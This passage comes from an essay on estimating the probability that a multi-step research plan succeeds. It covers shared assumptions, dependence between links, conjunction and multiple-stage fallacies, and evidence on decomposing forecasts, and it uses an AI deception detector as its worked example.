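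About three-fifths of the failures in the six-link plan occur in the 30 per cent of cases where the assumption is false. Engineers call this pattern common-cause failure. A fire, flood or manufacturing fault can disable several components at once, and Ferson and colleagues write that such causes can often account for more of the risk than random faults in individual parts.

A hidden shared assumption can make a planner's estimate too low or too high, depending on whether the number for each link already allows for the assumption being false. A planner who allowed for that chance, wrote 0.8 beside each link and multiplied would get 26 per cent, which is too low. One who took the assumption for granted would have written 0.95 beside each link and got 74 per cent, which is too high. I suspect the second error is easy to miss, because people seldom list a premise as a risk when everybody in their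 field accepts it.

### One unknown success rate

The same thing happens when links share an unknown success rate, even if they don't share a premise about the world. Suppose a new team will carry out all six steps of a project, and the steps are independent for a team of known skill. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 if the team is good and 0.5 if it is poor. The planner thinks the team is equally likely to be good or poor.

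Suppose the six links in a chain either all have a 0.9 chance of success or all have a 0.5 chance, and the two cases are equally likely. The chance that all six succeed is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, which is 27 per cent. If each link's probability were instead 0.5 or 0.9 independently of the others, the average chance would be 0.7⁶, or 12 per cent, because a high value at one link would not make a high value at the next more likely.

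In general, for any uncertain success rate p that applies to all n links,

average of pⁿ ≥ (average of p)ⁿ

The curve of pⁿ bends upwards, so a rate above the average adds more to the chain probability than a rate equally far below it takes away. For two links, the chain probability exceeds the square of the average rate by exactly the variance of p. In the example the variance is 0.04, so the chance that the first two steps both succeed is 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.53.

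In an extreme case, a planner has no idea what the common rate is and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first link then has a probability of one half. After one success the next link has a probability of two thirds, after two successes three quarters, and so on, following a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The product for six links is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7, or one in seven, whereas treating the links as independent, each with a probability of one half, gives one in 64.

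Few planners know that little, and few plans have one rate throughout. The team's skill matters to the experiments it runs, but much less to whether a company's managers approve a budget. The correction applies only to links that really do share the unknown rate. (A planner's own optimism can also push several estimates in the same direction, but that is an error of judgement, separate from any connection between the events.)

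### When the product is a safe minimum

In both examples, the product of the marginals was too low. A result from reliability engineering gives a condition under which a planner can rely on this. Esary, Proschan and Walkup defined a strong form of positive dependence, which they called association, in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (1966), a report from Boeing's research laboratories. The journal version is *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967).

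The definition applies to a research plan if each link scores 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails. Some measures of progress never go down when one more link succeeds, such as "the first two links both hold" or "at least four links hold". The links are associated if every pair of such measures has a covariance of zero or more, meaning the two measures never tend to move in opposite directions.

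If the links are associated, the chain probability is at least the product of the marginals:

P(all links succeed) ≥ P(first succeeds) × P(second succeeds) × … × P(last succeeds)

The proof treats the success of the first link as one measure of progress and the joint success of all the others as another. Their covariance can't be negative, so the chance that all the links succeed is at least the chance that the first succeeds times the chance that all the others do. Repeating this step for the remaining links shows that the chance that all the links succeed is at least the product of their separate chances of success. The same reasoning applied to failures shows that the chance that every link fails is also at least the product of their separate chances of failure.

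Nobody could check every possible measure of progress for a real plan, but a planner can check the causes behind the links instead. Esary and colleagues also proved that independent variables are associated, and that any quantities that never fall when associated variables rise are associated too. The links are therefore associated if their causes are independent and improving any cause never hurts any link. The shared-assumption model passes this test because the truth of the assumption helps all six links, and each link's remaining luck affects only that link.

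The condition applies to the links as a group, so checking them two at a time is not enough. Ahmed, Langberg and Leon (1978), in *Two Concepts of Positive Dependence*, give an example that can be restated as a chain of three links. There are eight equally likely scenarios. The first link succeeds in scenarios 1, 2, 3 and 4, the second in 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the third in 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each link has a probability of one half, and each pair succeeds together in two of the eight scenarios, as independent links would. But all three links never succeed together, whereas independent links would do so with probability one in eight.

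Ahmed and colleagues also prove a version for a single common factor. If the links are independent once the factor is known, and a higher value of the factor makes no link less likely to succeed, the product of the marginals is again a minimum. They use a factor with two values to show why the second condition matters. One value forces the first quantity to zero and leaves the second free, and the other does the reverse, so the two quantities are never positive together. A common cause therefore makes links rise and fall together only if it affects them in the same direction.

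### Links that oppose each other

Suppose researchers have developed 100 methods for making AI systems safer, and half of them are strong, meaning they would prevent serious harm. Developers adopt 20 per cent of the strong methods and 80 per cent of the weak ones, perhaps because the strong ones are expensive to run.

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
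| Weak | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Half of the methods are strong and developers adopt half of all methods, so multiplying the two proportions suggests that 25 per cent are both strong and adopted. The true figure is 10 per cent. An adoption rate of 50 per cent would look healthy in a survey, even though four out of five adopted methods would be weak.

Health researchers have described something similar. Glasgow, Lichtenstein and Marcus (2003), in *Why Don't We See More Translation of Health Promotion Research to Practice?*, criticise the assumption that success in a controlled trial leads naturally to success in ordinary practice, arguing that the two call for inherently different characteristics. *From Research-to-Practice*, which concerns a programme for home care workers, adds that some interventions fail to spread because they are too complex, costly or effortful. If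 the features that produce a good trial result also make a programme hard to run, then success in the trial makes success in ordinary practice less likely.

Links can also compete for a fixed resource, so that success in one makes success in another less likely. If a team has twelve months both to validate its method and to build a version that engineers can use, spending more time on one leaves less for the other. In *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*, Joag-Dev and Proschan study negative association, the opposite of association. One of their applications is sampling without replacement, where drawing an item leaves fewer for later draws. When links are negatively associated, the probability that the whole chain holds is at most the product of the links' marginal probabilities.

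Opposition can be hard to notice in a long chain because it may be slight between any two links. Imagine that six links each succeed 80 per cent of the time. In 80 of every 100 projects exactly one link fails, in the other 20 exactly two fail, and every link is equally likely to be among the failures. No project succeeds. Yet if each link is scored 1 or 0, the correlation between any two of them is only −0.17, compared with +0.33 in the shared-assumption model. Ferson and colleagues list as a myth the idea that analysts can safely ignore small correlations, and this invented case shows how misleading that idea can be for a chain.

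### Alignment links that may move together

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of the work is on today's models, in the hope that it will carry over to more capable ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states this premise unusually clearly. It sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and lists the assumptions on which that approach relies.

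One assumption Shah and colleagues make is "approximate continuity", that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test their methods as models improve, and prepare for the next several increases in scale instead of for arbitrarily capable systems. The assumption does not limit how fast progress can be in calendar time. They also think powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they focus on safeguards that fit easily into how models are currently built.

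In the detector example, at least three links seem to depend on a premise like this. A classifier trained on a small model's activations is more likely to work on frontier models if they represent deception in a similar way. It is more likely to work in deployment if models behave there as they did in testing, and more likely to stay in use if the next generation of models requires only retraining the classifier, not a new method. Adoption may also depend on the premise, since a tool designed for the current pipeline would cost more to install in a different one.

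All of this is conjecture. Shah and colleagues document the assumptions but don't estimate how much each link depends on them. Nobody seems to have measured whether methods that carry over to larger models also stay in use longer.

The last link could even move the other way. If future models closely resemble present ones, output filters and other existing safeguards should also keep working, and they may catch the same deceptive answers as the detector. The detector would then be more likely to work but less likely to be needed. This is also conjecture, but if it's right, the links in this chain are not positively associated, and the product of their marginal probabilities isn't a guaranteed minimum for the probability that the whole chain holds.

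### Strength and cost

The strength of a method and its adoption by developers are the two links most likely to work against each other. The argument is that stronger methods have larger drawbacks, and developers avoid methods with large drawbacks. Researchers call these drawbacks a "safety tax" or "alignment tax", which usually means a loss of general ability but can include slower or more expensive operation.

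There is some evidence for the first part. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets. The better safety result came with the larger loss of general ability, though two datasets are weak evidence of a trend. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares several ways of training models to refuse harmful requests and finds that none met all three of its criteria for good alignment without a practical drawback. Models trained to reason about safety first needed more computation to run. ORPO, which trains on preferences between answers, led to unnecessary refusals on 31.6 per cent of prompts in a standard test.

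Other work gives reasons to doubt that the trade-off is general. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations fail, points out that studies of the alignment tax measure several different things under particular conditions. It recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one reduces the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to the text a model first trains on improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

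The same paper asserts the second part of the argument, that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique if it is simple to add and does little damage to capabilities. This is plausible, but the paper offers it as advice to researchers and doesn't support it with a count of adopted and rejected methods.

Even if both parts are true, the combined effect may be modest. Suppose that 70 per cent of strong methods are costly, compared with 30 per cent of weak ones, and that developers adopt 20 per cent of costly methods and 60 per cent of cheap ones. They would adopt 32 per cent of the strong methods and 48 per cent of the weak ones. With equal numbers of each, 16 per cent of all methods would be both strong and adopted, compared with 20 per cent if strength and adoption were independent. This gap of 4 percentage points is much smaller than the one between 10 and 25 per cent, even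 though the difference at each stage is 40 points.

Strength could also help adoption. A company that has had a public failure may want the method that works best and be willing to pay for it, and its engineers can more easily defend a method with clear results to a manager. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger, so the figures of 20 and 80 per cent illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how developers behave.

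### How to expose dependence in a plan

A planner can find most of the important dependence in three steps. The first is to list what must be true for each link to succeed and look for premises that appear more than once. Every pair of links needs checking, even those far apart in the chain, because, as Ferson and colleagues warn, X can be independent of Y, and Y of Z, without X being independent of Z. In the detector plan, a developer's decision to adopt might have little to do with the links before and after it, while those two links both depend on how much models change.

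It helps to have someone outside the project read the list, because team members are least likely to write down a premise they all share. Shah and colleagues similarly recommend that the people who try to break safeguards be separate from the people who built them, to reduce the risk of shared blind spots. The outside reader should also mark any premise that would help one link and hurt another, such as a decision to spend more on computing.

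Second, the planner estimates the links separately for each scenario. The planner gives each important shared premise a probability, estimates every link once assuming the premise is true and once assuming it is false, and multiplies the link estimates only within a scenario. Here are invented numbers for the detector, with a 60 per cent chance that models stay similar. Each entry assumes that the earlier links have held.

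| Link | Models stay similar (60%) | Models change (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It holds on frontier models | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| It works under deployment conditions | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| A developer adopts it | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| It stays in use as models change | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.7 |
| It prevents harm that other safeguards would have missed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
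| All six links | 6.1% | 0.9% | 4.1% |

The links' weighted averages are the same six numbers as in the original plan, and multiplying them gives 3.4 per cent. Estimating by scenario gives 4.1 per cent. The correction is much smaller than in the shared-assumption model because only three links depend on the premise. If the last link moves the other way, with 0.4 when models stay similar and 0.65 when they change, the total returns to 3.4 per cent because the two kinds of dependence almost exactly cancel.

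People can usually handle only two or three scenarios. Three yes-or-no premises produce eight, and if each scenario has six links, someone has to make 48 estimates, most of which will be guesses.

The third step is to ask the conditional questions in order. A planner who is asked "How likely is the detector to work in deployment?" may give a marginal probability. A better question is "Suppose the detector is real and works on frontier models. How likely is it to work in deployment?" In the table above, success on frontier models should raise the planner's confidence that models have stayed similar from 60 per cent to 80 per cent. The probability that the detector works in deployment then rises from 0.5 to 0.55, and the probability of continued use, given success at the earlier links, rises from 0.7 to 0.77. Multiplying the revised link probabilities gives 4.1 per cent again. If a planner's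 answers don't agree with the scenario estimate, at least one of the two needs rechecking.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is a well-known example of using conditional estimates. It breaks an argument for catastrophe into premises, assigns them conditional probabilities, and estimates the overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 at more than 10 per cent. It also acknowledges that this method has biases of its own.

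Reversing the question makes opposition between links easier to spot. Someone who has estimated how often developers adopt strong methods can ask what share of adopted methods are strong. In the example of 100 methods, 50 per cent are strong, developers adopt 20 per cent of the strong ones, and they adopt 50 per cent of all methods. Strong methods therefore make up 10 of the 50 adopted, or 20 per cent. A planner who believes that most adopted methods are strong can't also hold those three estimates, and has to decide which of them to change.

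## How people misjudge the probability of a chain

People who guess the probability of a whole chain without doing any arithmetic tend to guess too high, while people who estimate each link and multiply may end up too low because they underestimate some of the links. Psychologists have studied the first mistake in experiments since the 1970s. The case for the second is based mostly on argument and a few well-known forecasts.

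### Bets on coloured marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between gambles, some of which depended on a single event and others on a series of events. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the details of one of her problems, which used three bets.

| Bet | How to win | Chance of winning |
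|---|---|---|
| Single draw | Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Seven in a row | Draw red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
| At least one in seven | Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, putting the marble back each time | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven successful draws in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one success in seven draws. Both times they picked the bet with the lower chance of winning.

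The bets differ by only two percentage points, so these choices show the direction of the error but little about its size. A liking for longer games can't explain them, because the bet that most people turned down also had seven draws. People seem to have formed a first impression from the share of red in the bag, which looks promising at 90 per cent but not at 10 per cent, and then adjusted it too little.

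Tversky and Kahneman call this anchoring. In another of their examples, secondary-school pupils had five seconds to estimate a product. The median guess was 2,250 in the group that saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 in the group that saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. The pupils had apparently worked out the first few steps and then adjusted the result upward by far too little. When people multiply probabilities, adjusting too little gives an answer that is too high, because every further factor makes the product smaller.

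Tversky and Kahneman apply this to planning. A new product succeeds only if each of a series of events occurs. Six independent links at 0.9 each have only a 53 per cent chance of all holding, but the planner has 0.9 in mind and overestimates the chance of success. The same error affects estimates of failure. Each link has only a 10 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that at least one fails is 47 per cent, so a guess that stays close to 10 per cent is too low. Tversky and Kahneman think this is why people underestimate the risk of breakdown in complex systems such as nuclear reactors.

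However, these bets provide no data on actual planners. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the contents of the bags, and the draws were independent. A research team has to guess its link probabilities, and it may be optimistic for other reasons, such as wanting the grant. The bets identify one cause of over-optimistic plans, but they don't show how much of the optimism it explains.

### Details that make a story more believable

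The conjunction fallacy is a separate error from the one Bar-Hillel found, though writers on planning often mention the two together. A person commits it by judging "A and B" more probable than A alone or B alone. That can't be true, because every case of "A and B" is also a case of A and a case of B. Bar-Hillel's subjects misjudged a product of probabilities while comparing different bags, so they did not break this rule.

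*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) gives the standard example. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. The great majority of subjects ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "Linda is a bank teller". When the researchers described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone got the order right. People seem to judge how well the statement fits the description, and the added detail improves the fit.

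Adding a cause to a prediction can also make it seem more probable, which matters more for a theory of impact. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 per cent for the suspension and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times as high, even though it required an additional event.

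Some psychologists object that the Linda result reflects how people interpret language more than how they judge probability. A reader who sees "bank teller" beside "bank teller and feminist" may take the first to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case the popular ranking is not a mistake. This objection is weaker for the Istanbul result, because no forecaster saw both versions.

A well-told sequence of steps in a research plan can raise a reader's confidence when it should lower it. "Developers will adopt the detector" gives no reason why they would. "A scandal over a deceptive chatbot will frighten the industry, and developers will adopt the detector" includes a reason, but it is less probable because it requires both events to happen.

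Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people misjudge chains partly because they find it easier to judge an effect given its cause than to judge both together, so they think of the link probability first and it raises their estimate of the chain probability. To check whether people simply confuse the two, Tversky and Kahneman asked about a health survey of men. People who had committed the conjunction fallacy estimated, on average, that 45 per cent of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A separate group, asked what share of the men over 55 had had one, said 59 per cent. So the fallacy isn't simply a misreading of the question, though the conditional probability could still act as an anchor.

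Small changes to the question made the error much less common. In the original version, 65 per cent of respondents gave a higher figure for "over 55 and has had a heart attack" than for "has had a heart attack". When Tversky and Kahneman first asked for the share of men over 55, the error rate fell to 31 per cent. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, the rate was 25 per cent.

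### The multiple-stage fallacy

A planner who writes down the links and multiplies their probabilities avoids both of these errors, at least in the arithmetic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and human reasoning, thinks the planner then runs into a worse one. In what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, someone lists the stages leading to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and reports a tiny result. He objects that this can make almost any claim look unlikely, including claims about things that later happen.

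The chain rule is a theorem, so errors must come from how people apply it. Yudkowsky blames three habits, in a passage that Kaufman (2016) quotes in full in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. People use unconditional probabilities where the rule requires conditional ones. They forget that there may be other routes to an outcome, which can make some of the listed stages optional. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so a long enough list of stages will push the product towards zero.

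He adds that even forecasters who know they should use conditional probabilities find it hard to do so, because imagining that four surprising things have happened changes a person's mind much less than watching them happen. A forecaster may write "given that stages one to four succeeded" but then estimate the next stage's probability by picturing a world in which those stages probably would have failed.

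An ordinary journey to work shows how reluctance to give high probabilities distorts the estimate for a chain. The journey might have ten steps that must all go well, such as the alarm going off, the commuter waking and the bus coming. If each step has a 99.5 per cent chance of going well, the commuter arrives about 95 per cent of the time. Someone who feels that it is unreasonable to be more than 90 per cent confident in any step will calculate about 35 per cent. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially prone to this error, because they have learned that events which others call 90 per cent certain often happen less than 90 per cent of the time. That lesson is sound for a single forecast, but applying it to each of the ten steps makes the combined estimate much too low.

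Yudkowsky also warns that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. His own advice is to give up the method altogether.

One online commenter used a six-stage estimate to argue against multiplying the probabilities of stages. The commenter put the chance of not underestimating the first probability at 90 per cent, and the chances for the later, harder ones at 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50 per cent. Multiplied together, these give only an 8 per cent chance of building a correct model. The argument is a joke, but a fair one, because it relies on the method it criticizes and would discredit itself if it worked.

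### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example is a forecast by Nate Silver, founder of the statistics site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015, Silver argued that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination for president: a free-for-all, a period of heightened scrutiny, the contests in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and an endgame. He gave Trump at best an even chance of surviving each stage. Multiplying six probabilities of one half gives 1.6 per cent, which Silver gave as about 2 per cent.

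By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50 per cent each would have left him with a 25 per cent chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, gave him 75 per cent. That corresponds to something like 0.8 for winning enough delegates and 0.9 for getting through the endgame. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver had pictured the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, rather than a Trump who had already passed four stages.

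Invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose that in August 2015 there was a one-in-five chance that Trump was an unusually strong candidate, who would pass each stage with probability 0.9. Otherwise he would pass each with probability 0.4. His marginal probability for any one stage is then exactly 0.5:

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5

His chance of passing all six is seven times what Silver's multiplication gives:

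0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ = 0.106 + 0.003 = 0.11

A candidate who has passed four stages is very probably the strong one, and his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent. A forecaster could therefore have correctly given every stage a probability of 0.5 and still misjudged the chance of nomination badly. It's easy to choose such numbers with hindsight, though, and the arithmetic doesn't prove that Silver made this kind of error.

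Silver gave a different diagnosis in May 2016. Most FiveThirtyEight forecasts came from statistical models, but The Advocate quotes him as admitting that the early Trump numbers were "subjective odds", or educated guesses. He and his colleagues had been "basically acting like pundits". He was also slow to change his mind. He still gave Trump a single-digit chance at the end of 2015 (The Advocate) and a 12 or 13 per cent chance in early January (Fortune, 2016).

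Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, agrees that the lack of a real model was a mistake. He thinks the data had pointed towards Trump for a long time and Silver went beyond the data. If so, a single overall guess from Silver would also have been too low, and the six stages did little harm beyond making his estimate look rigorous. Wang also mentions Silver's later claim that he should have started from 10 to 12 per cent.

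One nomination isn't enough to decide between these accounts. Events with a 2 per cent chance do happen, and many people who never divided the contest into stages were just as surprised. Trump's win was five and a half times as probable on a forecast of 11 per cent as on one of 2 per cent, so it is evidence for the higher number, but it is much weaker evidence about why the lower number was wrong.

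### Kaufman's defence of the method

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them. Kaufman listed everything that could go wrong, estimated a probability for each item, and multiplied to get the chance that none would happen. Yudkowsky called the post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

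Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. He knew, for instance, that the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics organisation were connected, so his probability for the bankruptcy assumed that society had survived. For the later stages, he had tried to imagine the world in which they would happen. He thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world able to do it would probably have very cheap computers.

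He also considered alternative routes, such as reviving the body itself, but he put that one below 0.1 per cent because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. His low estimate doesn't look like motivated scepticism, since he had wanted cryonics to work and had set the probability at which he would sign up before building the model. The model's estimate fell below that threshold.

Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine a run of successes as vividly as if one had seen them, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. He was trying to avoid the habit Yudkowsky described, but his first version had so many "other" categories that together they gave a 75 per cent chance of failure for unspecified reasons. He later corrected this.

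Kaufman's argument for estimating a chain from its steps is that businesses do this all the time with conversion funnels, the series of steps between, say, visiting a shop's website and paying for something. He reports, without giving data, that these estimates do pretty well, and much better than estimates of the overall rate made without the steps.

An online shop's sales funnel has advantages that a research plan lacks. Suppose 1,000 people visit the website, 200 put something in the basket, 100 of those begin to pay, and 80 finish. The rates are 20, 50 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 8 per cent. Each rate is automatically conditional, because the shop counts only the people who reached that step, and next week's visitors will probably behave much like this week's. There is no comparable data on how often deception detectors get from paper to product, so the rates for a research plan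 have to be guessed. The success of funnels supports multiplying measured conditional rates, whereas Yudkowsky objects to multiplying guessed ones.

### Reviewers who are high or low throughout

Another example is Joe Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, whose six premises run from the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI to an existential catastrophe. Several reviewers gave their own probability for each premise, so readers can check whether reviewers who gave a high number for one premise tended to give high numbers for the others.

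An online analysis converted each estimate to log-odds, a scale that spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1, and then correlated the estimates for each pair of premises. The six premises form 15 pairs, and the correlation was positive for 13 of them. If the signs were decided by independent coin tosses, 13 or more would be positive about 0.4 per cent of the time.

The analyst tells readers to place almost no trust in that figure. The 15 correlations come from the same few people and the same six columns of numbers, so they aren't independent. The analyst also left out one anonymous reviewer, had to fill in some stages for another, and wonders whether the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

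The analysis suggests that this pattern arises because one general belief can affect two estimates that look separate. For example, a reviewer who believes that technology often advances in sudden jumps may expect AI to be hard to align and also expect a misaligned AI to take over quickly. When that reviewer tries to imagine the first prediction being wrong, they tend to keep the general belief, which then shapes the second prediction.

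Correlation between reviewers' estimates is different from dependence between the events they are estimating. Suppose a confident reviewer gives 0.9 to each of two links and a doubtful reviewer gives 0.5 to each. Their estimates for the two links are perfectly correlated, yet both reviewers may think the links are independent, so that learning that the first succeeded would not change their estimate for the second. Conversely, if ten reviewers all gave the same two numbers, their estimates would have no correlation, even if they all believed that the links succeed or fail together.

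A funder combining several reviews of a chain should multiply the link probabilities within each review and then average the results. If any of the reviewers could be right, the links share an unknown success rate, so their outcomes are correlated. Averaging the reviewers' estimates for each link before multiplying then gives too low an answer.

### Whether breaking a forecast into steps helps

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Unpacking a description into its parts usually raises the event's judged probability. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same. Unpacking the alternative lowers the judged probability of the original event. Doctors made the same kind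 of error when they judged a hypothetical patient.

These experiments split an event into alternatives joined by "or", whereas a chain's links are joined by "and". The result is still relevant to chains, because a chain fails if any necessary link fails. "The plan fails" can be written out as "the finding is false, or it doesn't carry over to larger models, or no developer wants it". If support theory applies here, listing the possible failures this way should make failure seem more likely. But presenting the links as a story in which each success causes the next may make success seem more likely, just as mentioning an invasion of Poland made a suspension of diplomatic relations seem more likely. A sceptic and an advocate could therefore describe the same six links and move their readers in opposite directions.

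Support theory gives no way to tell which description of an event produces the more accurate estimate. Two different answers to the same question can't both be right, but unpacking may correct an estimate that was too low or inflate one that was already right. The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues report experiments with sums both above and below 1 in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*.

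The most direct test of accuracy concerns quantities instead of probabilities. For *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a university newspaper in Oregon and gave them questions with known answers. They randomly assigned some people to estimate the answer directly and others to estimate components that multiplied to give it. They measured error as the ratio between the estimate and the truth, so a perfect answer scores 1 and an answer ten times too high or too low scores 10. These are seven of the ten questions.

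| Quantity to estimate | Typical error, direct | Typical error, from components |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year in the US | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest in bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in a year | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

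Breaking a question into components improved the answers for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions, sometimes enormously, but worsened them for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong conclude that this method helps when the answer is an extreme number that people are very unsure about, and often hurts otherwise.

They also expect decomposition to help when the parts are easier to estimate than the whole and the errors in the parts are not in the same direction. The question about Argentine immigrants did not meet the first condition, since people were as unsure of each component as of the total. A later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, also warns that multiplying is especially sensitive to errors in the same direction.

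This doesn't clearly favour breaking up a research plan. People have little feel for a probability as extreme as one in ten million, but most plans that anyone would fund have between a 1 and 60 per cent chance of success. Some links are easier to judge than the whole plan. The team behind the deception detector, for example, knows a good deal about whether its finding is real. But to judge the later links, the team has to imagine a developer's decision several years away, after a series of successes, which may be no easier than judging the whole plan. A planner who avoids high numbers will also do so at every link, so the errors will all be in the same direction.

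Evidence on multiplying probabilities is scarce. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post that looks for studies of this practice, relies mainly on a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared forecasts made in parts with forecasts made whole. The successes they cite come mostly from time series, such as sales figures, where forecasters did better by estimating the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. They also cite a warning that breaking up a judgement can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the extra questions tire people.

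A series of sales figures is very different from a chain of yes-or-no events, and the post concludes that the evidence for breaking questions into parts is weak. A commenter on the same post under its other title, *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak*, points out that this practice is one of the "commandments" for superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The commenter knew of no randomised trial of the commandments.

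The post proposes a quick test in which four forecasters spend 20 minutes on each question, randomly assigned to either multiply the probabilities of the stages or forecast the outcome directly. Working in parallel, they could make 70 forecasts in under six hours. That would be enough to reveal a large difference between the methods, but probably not a small one. The test would also cover only questions that resolve soon, whereas research plans take years.

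Writing out the links of a plan is useful for reasons besides accuracy. It gives other people specific claims to dispute. It can also reveal a requirement the planner missed, which skill at guessing the overall probability wouldn't fix. But calculating the product of the links' probabilities doesn't in itself make it more trustworthy.

### Checks on an estimate

A planner can guard against both kinds of error by separately estimating the probability of the whole chain. This estimate should come first, or from someone who hasn't seen the product of the step probabilities, because people's guesses shift toward numbers they have just seen. In one experiment Tversky and Kahneman describe, subjects watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped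 at 65.

Suppose an experienced colleague gives the deception detector a 20 per cent chance of preventing harm, while a researcher's estimates for its six links multiply to 3.4 per cent. If the links were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 0.76 to reach 20 per cent, compared with about 0.57 to reach 3.4 per cent. The two can compare their estimates link by link to find where they disagree. The colleague may know that large models represent deception much as small ones do, or may have forgotten that the detector has to stay in use. If the colleague can't name a link that should be higher, the 20 per cent probably came from finding the overall story convincing.

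The planner should also compare the estimate with a base rate, the share of similar projects that got equally far. For the detector, which has an estimated 9.6 per cent chance of reaching adoption, the base rate is the share of comparable published methods that developers adopted. If developers had adopted two in 100, the planner would need a reason to think this detector was nearly five times as promising as usual. If they had adopted 20 in 100, the planner should look for links whose probabilities are too low or routes to adoption that the chain leaves out. A base rate is least useful when the project really differs from its predecessors. Silver compared Trump with candidates who had led briefly and faded, such as Herman Cain and Michele Bachmann, but Trump turned out to be a different kind of candidate.

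Finally, the planner can vary the number of steps by describing the plan in three links, then six, then twelve, and estimating each version afresh, preferably with different people. A planner who gives every link a probability of 0.8 will get 51 per cent from three links, 26 per cent from six and 7 per cent from twelve, even though the plan is the same. For the twelve-link version to agree with the three-link version, each of its links would need a probability of about 0.95. A planner who is reluctant to give probabilities that high will get a lower result just by dividing the plan into more links.

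If dividing a chain into more steps lowers the estimated probability, and the longer list adds no requirement that the shorter one missed, the drop comes from the planner's reluctance to assign high probabilities. The best version to keep is the one with steps that resemble events whose frequency someone has measured, even if it has only two or three steps.

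## Finding and testing the weakest link

A research plan is usually less likely to succeed than its weakest link, because its links can fail for separate reasons. The lowest link probability is therefore only an upper limit on the chain probability. Six independent links at 0.8 each, for instance, give a chain probability of only 26 per cent. The proverb that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link is roughly true of a steel chain under a steady load, because the other links can bear any weight that the weakest can.

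The weakest link still matters to a planner deciding where to spend a few spare months. The best choice depends on how long each improvement would take and on whether the planner wants to strengthen a link or learn more about it.

### What a stronger link is worth

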